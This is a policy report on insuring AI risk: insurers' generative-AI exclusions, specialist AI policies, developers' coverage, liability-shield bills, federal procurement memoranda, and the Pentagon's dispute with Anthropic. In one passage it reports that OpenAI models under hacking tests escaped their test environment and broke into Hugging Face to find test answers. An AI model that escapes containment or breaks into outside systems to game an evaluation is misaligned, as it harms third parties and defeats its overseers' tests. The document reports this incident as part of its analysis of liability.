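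The amount would depend on a guess, though. If the true figure were one in ten thousand, the right addition would be $100 million. The method also fails if the first serious failure is the catastrophe, because no earlier case would have reached a court.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for AI losses too large for private insurers. If the government provided this cover free, developers would pay nothing to insure against the most damaging accidents. Trout proposes that they pay the government a premium based on their risk, but the government would then have to estimate the chance of an accident that private insurers had declined to price.

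## What insurers have done about AI risk

Most businesses that use AI have never bought insurance specifically for it. They rely on policies that predate generative AI and neither mention nor exclude AI. Lawyers and brokers call this silent cover. Insurers that provide it may have to pay for AI losses they didn't account for when setting premiums, and since 2025 many have been preparing to stop providing it.

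Insurers' caution is easy to understand. According to CSIS, the total number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew about elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. The losses also vary too much for an average to be meaningful. Air Canada lost C$812 when its chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount, while Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

### What the exclusions remove

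Verisk, a data company, drafts the standard forms used for most US business insurance. Since January 2026 it has offered three forms that let insurers exclude claims arising out of generative AI from general liability cover. This cover pays when outsiders say a business injured them, damaged their property or wronged them in some other way, such as by defaming them. The table is based on Verisk's description of the forms in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

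| Form | Injury and property damage | Defamation and similar wrongs |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Removed | Removed |
| CG 40 48 | Still covered | Removed |
| CG 35 08 | Removed from separate cover for products and finished work | Not affected |

Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives a customer bad advice that starts a fire, and also falsely accuses a supplier of fraud. A policy with CG 40 47 would cover neither claim, while one with CG 40 48 would cover only the fire. CG 35 08 would apply to a manufacturer whose heater caught fire because an AI system wrote the wrong instructions for it.

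W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers' and professional liability insurance. It bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. The exclusion also applies to developing AI, so a developer that accepted it would have almost no cover left.

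Cyber insurance has changed least. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, many insurers still treat an AI-related data breach like any other, and some have confirmed in writing that they cover deepfake fraud. But insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a single failure can end up covered by none of them. Whether a policy pays may depend on how the plaintiff describes the claim. A claim that a hiring tool discriminates falls under the employment policy, while a claim that its software is faulty falls under the technology policy, and either policy may exclude AI.

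### How many insurers use them

State regulators approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers to exclude AI from coverage, The Information reported in April 2026. The applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By summer, more than 60 insurance groups had filed for exclusions, most using Verisk's forms.

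These figures count the permissions insurers have obtained, so they don't measure how many policies use them. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Regulators mostly check that insurers are solvent and treat consumers fairly, so their approval doesn't mean they think AI is uninsurable.

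Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly but notes that an insurer with a broad exclusion may lose customers to one without. Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry that AI is uninsurable is exaggerated. They point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

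CSIS fears that exclusions will slow the spread of AI, because many businesses can't take on activities they can't insure. Developers' sales don't show a slowdown yet. Anthropic had more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. However, insurers normally add an exclusion only when a business renews its policy, so many of the developers' customers may not have one yet.

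### What the new AI policies pay for

A few insurers and start-ups sell policies that name AI explicitly. PYMNTS reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold the oldest of these products, aiSure, since 2018. The seller of an AI tool guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. If the seller promised that a mortgage-screening tool would make errors on no more than 2% of applications and it made errors on 5%, Munich Re would pay what the seller owed. Nobody has to prove carelessness, but both sides have to agree beforehand on what to measure. In one case, Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it.

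Armilla sells liability cover on behalf of Chaucer and Axis Capital, which operate in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The cover pays up to $25 million for losses from false or inaccurate outputs, poor performance and breaches of regulations. Testudo, another Lloyd's-backed start-up, covers businesses against lawsuits over harm from their generative AI. Its chief executive said it can quote a price within an hour, based on who supplies the underlying model, what the business uses it for and what kind of business it is (Ross, 2026).

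The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) comes closest to what supporters of regulation by insurance have in mind. It offers up to $50 million of cover for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. To qualify, a company must meet AIUC's own safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check the company every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

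Some of these products exclude the businesses with the least control over AI. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those that use ChatGPT or another outside service.

### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They listed 55 AI risks, mostly from catalogues that security specialists maintain, and compared them with 26 insurance items: 14 AI policies or additions, six ordinary kinds of insurance and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. If they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

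Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 combinations. Of these, 53% were covered, 28% silent and 20% excluded.

The 53% is a poor measure of how much AI risk is insured. AI policies made up 14 of the 26 items, or 54%, so a different selection could easily have produced a different result. A policy with a $50 million limit also counts the same as one that pays only for emergency help after a deepfake. The coders relied mainly on public descriptions, so if an insurer's website said a policy covered false answers, they coded it as covered. Leung and colleagues accept that the actual contracts would probably support far fewer such codes.

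The count of exclusions may be too low because the coders marked a threat as excluded by Verisk's forms only if the published wording directly captures it. They counted three of the 55 threats this way, while Berkley's exclusion accounts for 39.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found much less coverage in 2025. It compared 14 AI risks with the eight main kinds of corporate insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two studies are compatible because the 2026 one included many specialist AI products. Some of the Geneva Association's exclusions probably also reflect only that businesses buy separate policies for separate risks. For example, businesses don't rely on general liability insurance to cover discrimination claims.

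Nine insurance products cover intellectual property infringement and eight cover false answers, but none covers the combined losses of many policyholders when one widely used model fails. Insurers must hold the most capital against this kind of loss.

A companion paper compared the coverage with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products cover a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, yet the incident records contain no example of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Insurers may be selling what they know how to measure, but the records may also miss gradual losses of accuracy because they are less likely to make the news. No insurer has published detailed claims records for any of the AI products, so outsiders can't tell how often these policies pay.

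### What cover the developers have

OpenAI's insurance cover, arranged by the broker Aon, has a limit of $300 million, according to an October 2025 Financial Times article that relied on people familiar with the policy. In better-understood kinds of insurance, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply AI models.

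Less is known about Anthropic's cover, but its copyright settlement gives some idea of how far its liabilities can exceed its insurance. Authors had sued the company for pirating about half a million books to train Claude, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the full amount. CSIS describes the settlement as coming from Anthropic's own funds, so insurers may have paid little or nothing. Anthropic made the first payment of $450 million in August 2026, according to AllMind.

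The settlement is five times OpenAI's reported limit, but Anthropic takes in that much in about eight days at its third-quarter rate. The company had about $131 billion on hand even before its listing (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company with that much money can do without a policy worth a few hundred million dollars, so threatening to cancel one gives an insurer very little leverage.

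Both developers have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are in-house insurers like those Alphabet and Microsoft already own. The parent company funds its captive, so the developer does not have to persuade an outsider that it is careful unless the captive passes some of the risk to a reinsurer. Anthropic also reportedly considered using investors' money to pay for future settlements.

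OpenAI's pending cases could easily cost it more than $300 million. News publishers are suing it and Microsoft over copyright, and their evidence includes private remarks by executives describing AI products as substitutes for journalism (Brittain, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft Execs' Quotes Threaten AI Copyright Defense, News Outlets Argue*). Families have sued over suicides that they say ChatGPT encouraged. In October 2026, eight states sued over harms to their residents (Jones, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*).

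A ruling about Meta suggests that insurers could contest some of these claims. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims that it had carelessly designed its social media to be addictive. Plaintiffs who blame ChatGPT's design are making a similar argument, though OpenAI's policies may be worded differently.

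California's case concerns something closer to loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Jones (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* that the state accuses OpenAI of developing a dangerous product.

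Insurance would be of limited use against the lawsuit that several non-profits filed in November. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports that they want a court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division from developing frontier models any further. A policy might cover a developer's legal fees, but it couldn't restore its right to build models.

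### Who pays when a customer's model fails

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI models, because developers limit their liability to those businesses. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. Anthropic and other developers have similar terms.

Suppose the retailer in the earlier example pays OpenAI $200,000 a year, and a court orders it to pay the supplier $10 million for the false accusation. If the retailer's policy doesn't mention AI, its insurer pays. The insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI, but it would normally have no better claim than the retailer had, so it could get back at most $200,000. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the retailer pays the $10 million itself and can recover the same $200,000. The exclusion costs the retailer $9.8 million but doesn't change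 how much OpenAI could have to pay.

A retailer that can't insure its chatbot could demand a higher cap on the developer's liability before it signs, but its threat to go elsewhere is weak if other developers offer the same cap. CSIS finds that even very large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few developers sell frontier models and their terms are similar.

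Intellectual property is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has given uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). Developers therefore have more reason to worry about their training data than about their models defaming people.

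The caps also don't apply to Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI and could therefore sue for its full losses. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete log of what the models did and $100 million of computing power for the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

### Whether insurers have changed what developers do

No insurer is publicly known to have changed how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases its models. Policies are confidential, and OpenAI's insurers presumably asked questions before they offered $300 million of cover, so some influence may have gone unreported. Any such influence is unlikely to be large, because a four-week delay might cost more than the whole policy is worth.

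Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its own evaluations or monitoring show that a model needs more testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Directors' and officers' insurance might give insurers more influence than ordinary liability cover. It protects a company's leaders from paying for lawsuits themselves, and an individual director can't absorb a large judgment as Anthropic can. Sellers reports that Anthropic is paying more for this insurance, though listed companies generally pay more for it anyway. An insurer could in theory offer a discount to a board that commissioned outside tests.

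Insurers have had more contact with the businesses that use AI. Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an insurance adviser who sees insurers beginning to consider whether a company has rules for using AI, controls access to its data and trains its staff. The adviser could not confirm that these factors were yet a standard or decisive part of underwriting.

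This could eventually affect developers, because Testudo already considers who supplied the underlying model and could charge a business more for using a badly tested one. These surcharges would justify four weeks of testing only if they cost the developer about $500 million a year in lost sales. Testudo would also have to know which models had been tested badly, and it has no time to find out in the hour it takes to give a quote.

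Insurers may find it hardest to judge the most dangerous models. Most underwriters can't examine Anthropic's Mythos, for example, because the company restricts access to it. Public tests have also become so easy that insurers can't use them to tell the best models apart. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were having to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer that restricts a model for safety reasons may therefore find that model harder to insure, unless it lets an insurer's experts examine it.

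Standard-setting is the one area where insurers and frontier developers clearly work together. In July, AIUC published a report with co-authors from Aon, two insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced, and recommended a shared database of AI incidents. Better data would help insurers tell careful developers from careless ones. But developers who help write the standards can keep them easy to meet.

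Verisk will probably issue another set of exclusions next. It confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Such exclusions would protect insurers from claims over the next attack, but wouldn't give OpenAI a reason to test its models differently.

### Bills that would change who is liable

Several state bills would protect AI developers from lawsuits if their systems pass an outside check. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, would have the state license private "independent verification organisations" to test AI systems against set standards. Courts would presume that the developer of a verified system was not liable for harms the verification covered. To overcome this presumption, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged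 in deliberate misconduct, misled the verifier or hid risks it discovered later. California's SB 813 proposed similar protection. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027 in which verification counts as evidence in court.

Verification would give insurers information they now lack, and might persuade some to withdraw their exclusions. It would also weaken developers' incentive to do more than the verifier requires. In the earlier example of a $1 billion policy, testing that halved a 2% annual chance of a full claim could lower the premium by $10 million. If legal protection had already cut that chance to 0.5%, the same testing would lower the premium by only $2.5 million. The bargain improves safety only if the verifier requires more than developers would otherwise do for fear of being sued.

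Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours compulsory insurance, doubts that it would be. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. That removes one conflict of interest, but a verifier would still depend on developers for its fees. (Fathom, the non-profit that devised the model, paid for the CSIS report.)

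A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier within a year and repeat the check every six months. The verifier would report any weakness in the developer's safety controls, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A single four-week violation would cost at most $28 million, much less than a four-week delay. The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, which could remove some of the liability that gives developers a reason to buy insurance.

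## Conditions on government purchases of AI

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys without passing a law. In 2024 the US government told its agencies to ask developers for the results of their safety tests. It has since dropped that policy, and its current conditions mostly concern data, performance and political neutrality.

### Where a buyer can set terms

Suppose a state health department wants to buy a chatbot and have an outside laboratory spend four weeks testing the model behind it. The department could ask for the testing at six points.

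| Stage | What the department could require |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only companies that publish outside test results may bid |
| Specification | The chatbot must run on a model that a laboratory has tested for four weeks |
| Scoring | Bids earn extra points for outside testing |
| Contract clauses | The supplier must have each new model tested before the chatbot uses it |
| Testing | The department, or a laboratory it chooses, tests the model before and after the purchase |
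| Termination | The department may cancel if the supplier skips a test |

An eligibility rule is the strictest kind of condition, because a company that fails it can't make up for that with a low price. It is also risky for the buyer, because if no frontier developer qualifies, the department must drop the rule or do without the chatbot.

Awarding points for outside testing lets bidders choose whether to have their models tested, and the number of points can decide who wins. Suppose the department awards up to 40 of 100 points for price and 10 for outside testing. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and a bid twice as high gets 20. One developer has had its model tested and bids $12 million, while another hasn't and bids $10 million. If the bids are otherwise equal, the developer with the tested model scores 6.7 fewer points on price but 10 more for testing, so it wins. If testing earned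 only 5 points, it would lose.

Contract clauses matter more for AI than for most purchases because a developer may replace its model several times before the contract ends. A test before signing is weak evidence about the model the department will be using a year later.

### When a condition reaches other customers

A condition in a government contract can also affect other customers if the supplier finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same product. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a second one just for a government. If a large buyer insisted that developers remove certain virology papers from the training data, the model everyone else uses would probably change too.

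Filters, standing instructions and hosting are much cheaper to vary between customers than the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic launched government versions of their products, ChatGPT Gov and Claude Gov, in 2025. A government version can have looser safeguards than the public one. Anthropic said its Claude Gov models refuse less often when they handle classified material.

Even a condition on testing may not affect what a developer releases to other customers. If the health department requires only that a laboratory test each model before the department receives it, the developer can release the model to the public immediately and to the department four weeks later. Suppose a developer the size of Anthropic sells $1 billion a year to governments that set this condition. If a four-week delay loses a tenth of the period's sales, as assumed earlier, one such delay a year would cost the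 developer about $8 million, compared with $500 million if it held the model back from everyone.

Governments could instead demand testing before the developer releases the model to anyone. They could still threaten to withdraw at most $1 billion a year, so under the condition p × L > C, the developer would agree only if it thought they were more than 50% likely to cancel all their purchases. But even if testing delays only the release to governments, its findings can affect the public release, because a developer that learned of a dangerous flaw from a government laboratory would find it hard to justify leaving it in the public version.

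### The 2024 guidance

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. In September 2024, under President Biden, it issued memorandum M-24-18 (OMB, 2024). When an agency bought a general-purpose generative AI system for wide use, the contract had to require the supplier to document its tests, any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and what it had done about the problems it found. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis for the conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results.

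Agencies could choose which risks the documents covered. OMB encouraged them to include nine categories, among them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. Agencies could accept evidence from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested frontier models, so they would not have had to assess a model's knowledge of pathogens themselves. As far as practicable, contracts for AI that affected people's rights or safety also had to require suppliers to report serious incidents within 72 hours or another period suited to their severity.

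This condition was still mild because M-24-18 required suppliers to report their results but set no score that a model had to reach. A developer could have met it by documenting that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon, although an agency that read the document might have bought something else.

M-24-18 had little time to affect anyone. It applied to most new contracts only if the agency invited bids on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after its publication. The Trump administration rescinded it on 3 April, 11 days later. Contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to comply by 1 December 2024, but there appears to be no published count of how many did.

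### The 2025 replacements

Two April 2025 memoranda replaced it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect such things as someone's rights, benefits or safety. Agencies must provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and must stop or pause any high-impact use that falls short, according to the National Law Review. They must also publish an annual list of their AI uses and explain any waivers. Outsiders can therefore see which waivers agencies have reported, but not whether the other systems comply.

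OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) has applied to new invitations to bid, and to extensions of older contracts, since 30 September 2025. An agency must, as far as practicable, test the systems on offer before it chooses one, and the contract must let it keep testing afterwards. If the agency runs its own tests, it must use its own data, which the supplier should not see. Suppliers must give the agency enough access and time for testing. They may not train publicly available models on the government's non-public data without the government's consent.

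M-25-22 requires protection against lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes so expensive that an agency can't credibly threaten to leave. OMB also encourages a clause requiring a supplier to meet performance standards before it deploys a new version, or to go back to the old one if the new version fails. The health department in the example could use such a clause to require its four weeks of testing.

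M-25-22 omits the red-teaming documents, nine categories of risk and 72-hour reports that were in the 2024 policy, M-24-18. Agencies can still ask for them but no longer have to. A small change in wording may also let suppliers keep test results from the public. Under M-24-18, a contract could not stop an agency from disclosing its test results, but M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure.

Both purchasing memoranda leave most of the checking to the agency that buys the system, which mainly wants to know whether the system works for its purpose. A benefits office has little reason to test whether its chatbot could help someone design a pathogen, and probably has no staff who could run that test. Both memoranda also exempt intelligence agencies and national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses of AI are likely to be.

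### Political neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

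OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, put the order into effect that December. Agencies must ask each supplier for four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, often called a model card
- guidance for users
- a way to report biased answers

An agency can also request bias test results, the standing instructions given to the model, or a list of changes the developer made to satisfy foreign regulators.

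Providing the minimum documentation takes a frontier developer very little extra work, because the large developers already publish most of it. Their model cards often describe tests for dangerous capabilities, so an agency may receive that information too. But under M-26-04, agencies are meant to use the documents to judge neutrality and truthfulness. They may also ask about red-teaming, but the purpose is to find bias.

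M-26-04 tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier that lies about meeting a material requirement could also face triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

An agency would first have to detect the violation. Hickok (2026) objects that the policy lets suppliers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a way to report biased answers, but no published figures appear to show how many reports they have received or whether any supplier has lost a contract.

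M-26-04 is also unlikely to change the models the public uses. It lists instructions that a customer can add to a model among the controls an agency may consider, so a developer could respond to a complaint by adjusting only the government's version. OMB accepts that when an agency buys through a reseller, any change depends on whether the developer will cooperate. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

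### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, so a clause in its contracts can apply to much of the government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft published in March 2026, would have overridden suppliers' own terms of sale, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). It would also have let the government use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much as the Department of War demanded of Anthropic. These terms would have prevented a developer from enforcing its own ban on uses such as mass surveillance.

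GSA pulled back from that licence in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the large suppliers that still had major objections to the revised draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

GSA issued the clause, previously a draft, at the end of September as a deviation from its regulations. The deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to train and configure their models to be accurate and objective. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content"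 and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of a model at any time.

A supplier must tell the government within seven days of a material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails, makes its answers more biased or worsens its performance. If a developer made its model much more willing to answer questions about pathogens, the agency would find out and could stop using it. But the agency would not have approved the change beforehand, and the public might never hear about it.

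The power to suspend a model could also undermine safeguards, because the government can choose what to test for. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that an official could still use the accuracy wording to put political pressure on a supplier, although the final version leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

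The law firm Wiley says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service. Without the broad licence, fewer of a developer's restrictions on use are likely to conflict with it. Suppliers must report their own material violations within 72 hours and document how they vetted their subcontractors, so the government depends heavily on what suppliers tell it. The clause is too new to know how well they comply.

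GSA also narrowed the clause so that it normally applies only when the government is buying AI. A consulting firm that uses a model internally to write a report for an agency doesn't have to comply with it, which removes one way for the conditions to spread beyond government purchases of AI.

### California, the EU and the UK

California began earlier than the federal government. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare for generative AI, and the state published purchasing guidelines in March 2024. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in their offers, and the buying agency's chief information officer must assess the risks before the purchase. The assessment focuses on the planned use, so a chatbot that helps decide who gets benefits would get more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings, even if both ran on the same model.

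The EU's model contract clauses are more detailed but voluntary. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the latest version in March 2025. It has a full set of clauses for systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter set for others. Under the full set, a supplier must manage risks throughout the contract, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and let the buyer audit its compliance. "High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring or policing, so a public body could adopt every clause without learning whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

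The UK relies mostly on advice to public buyers. Under its 2020 guidelines, they should assess an AI system's likely effects and the quality of its data before inviting bids, and avoid lock-in. Cabinet Office guidance from 2025 lists questions buyers can ask about a supplier's use of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for severe risks under voluntary agreements with developers, but no general rule stops a department from buying a model the institute has not tested.

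| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Severe risks | Bias or individual rights | Political neutrality | Privacy or data rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-18 | Rescinded in April 2025 | Encouraged test results on weapons information | Yes | No | Yes |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | In force | No specific test | Yes | No | Yes |
| M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | No | Bias only | Yes | No |
| GSA clause | Mandatory in new contracts | Notice of weaker safeguards; optional safety tests | Optional bias tests | In reduced form | Yes |
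| California guidelines | In use since 2024 | No specific test | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | No specific test | Yes | No | Yes |
| UK guidance | Mostly advice | No specific test | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these rules makes a purchase depend on a model's results in tests for severe risks. The UK has nearly everything such a rule would need, because its testers already examine frontier models. It would only have to tell departments to use the results when buying AI.

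### Evidence from green buildings

The best evidence that public purchasing can change private markets comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines 735 Californian cities between 2001 and 2008. Some required new municipal buildings, but not private ones, to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features such as water efficiency. The study compares these cities with others of similar size, demographics and environmental preferences.

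LEED spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in the cities with a purchasing rule, according to NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. More local architects, contractors and other professionals also qualified as LEED specialists. Both effects reached neighbouring cities that had no rule. But the numbers were small, with the average city outside the four largest having fewer than two private LEED registrations over the eight years.

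A city that cares about green building might adopt a purchasing rule and also encourage private developers in other ways, such as approving their plans faster. Matching can't fully rule out that these other measures explain the results. The results from neighbouring cities make this less likely, because those cities had not adopted the policy. Simcoe and Toffel also left seven cities that regulated private buildings as well out of the main comparison.

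They think the rules worked mainly because municipal buildings guaranteed some demand for specialists who knew the standard. Until then, private developers had been waiting for specialists to learn it, while specialists had been waiting for customers. If the rules had worked by raising awareness, the effect should have been larger in cities whose residents already cared about the environment, but it was not larger there.

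Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys only a small share of the product, where buyers gain little directly, or where the standard is already mature. The first two warnings apply to frontier AI. Governments at all levels accounted for about 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, far more than their likely share of a frontier developer's sales. Owners of LEED buildings could charge 3% to 5% more rent, whereas four weeks of outside testing may earn a developer nothing.

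The third warning doesn't apply, because outside testing of AI has no settled standard and few laboratories can do it. A government that paid for such tests could help those laboratories grow, and a bank could then ask for the same test without designing its own. This seems more realistic than hoping that one agency's contract will delay a public release. But Simcoe and Toffel also mention that a fixed standard may lead suppliers to do just enough to pass, including some that would otherwise have done more.

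### What a one-dollar customer can demand

MeriTalk reported that when the Biden administration published M-24-18, an OMB official argued that federal purchasing has far-reaching effects because the government is the largest single buyer in the US economy. That size gives the government much less leverage over a developer it pays almost nothing.

In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also charged $1 for Claude and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. GSA negotiated these prices through OneGov, its programme for government-wide discounts. GSA was still signing new OneGov agreements in October 2026. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports one that runs until September 2028.

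If all 24 of the largest federal agencies had accepted OpenAI's offer, the company would have received $24. Running the model costs far more, so cancellation would have saved the company money. The loss L in the test p × L > C therefore consists almost entirely of what the developer hopes to gain later, such as full-price contracts and officials who are used to its product. Developers made these offers, which suggests that the later gains may be worth a lot to them. But a threat to withhold future contracts is weaker than a threat to stop current payments, because those contracts may never be signed anyway.

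Prices this low also distort the ordinary purchasing rules. In the health department's scoring system, a bid of $1 against Google's 47 cents would lose 21 points on price, twice as many as a developer could earn for outside testing. The department would therefore choose an untested model over a tested one to save 53 cents. If the government terminates an order for cause, GSA's new clause limits what the supplier owes for the cost of removing its system to 25% of the order, or 25 cents on a $1 order.

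The agency's bargaining position weakens as its staff come to rely on the product, and at renewal it could face a much higher price with little time to switch. M-25-22 suggests that agencies favour suppliers that avoid exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending with one company. An agency that accepts cheap offers from several developers at once is better protected because it can move its work between them.

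The government has the most leverage before it renews these agreements, when developers are competing to turn a trial into a paying contract. GSA also buys for many agencies, so developers can't easily replace one reluctant agency with another. GSA could offer full-price contracts only to developers that let an outside laboratory test each model for four weeks before anyone receives it. For a developer to accept, federal business would have to be worth more than the delay would cost. On the earlier assumptions, that means more than $500 million a year for Anthropic. No US purchasing rule has yet set such a condition.

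A government can raise L by threatening more than its own contract. For example, it can tell its other suppliers not to use a developer's models in their government work, as the Department of War did when it blacklisted Anthropic.

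## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, Anthropic and the US military had a good relationship. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War (the Pentagon) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

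Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

### "Any lawful use"

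In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. The department had therefore won most of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining before anyone made a threat.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that surveillance law predates AI. For example, if an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements, its analysts might have time to study a few hundred people, but a model could study everyone in the records. Amodei also objected that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause.

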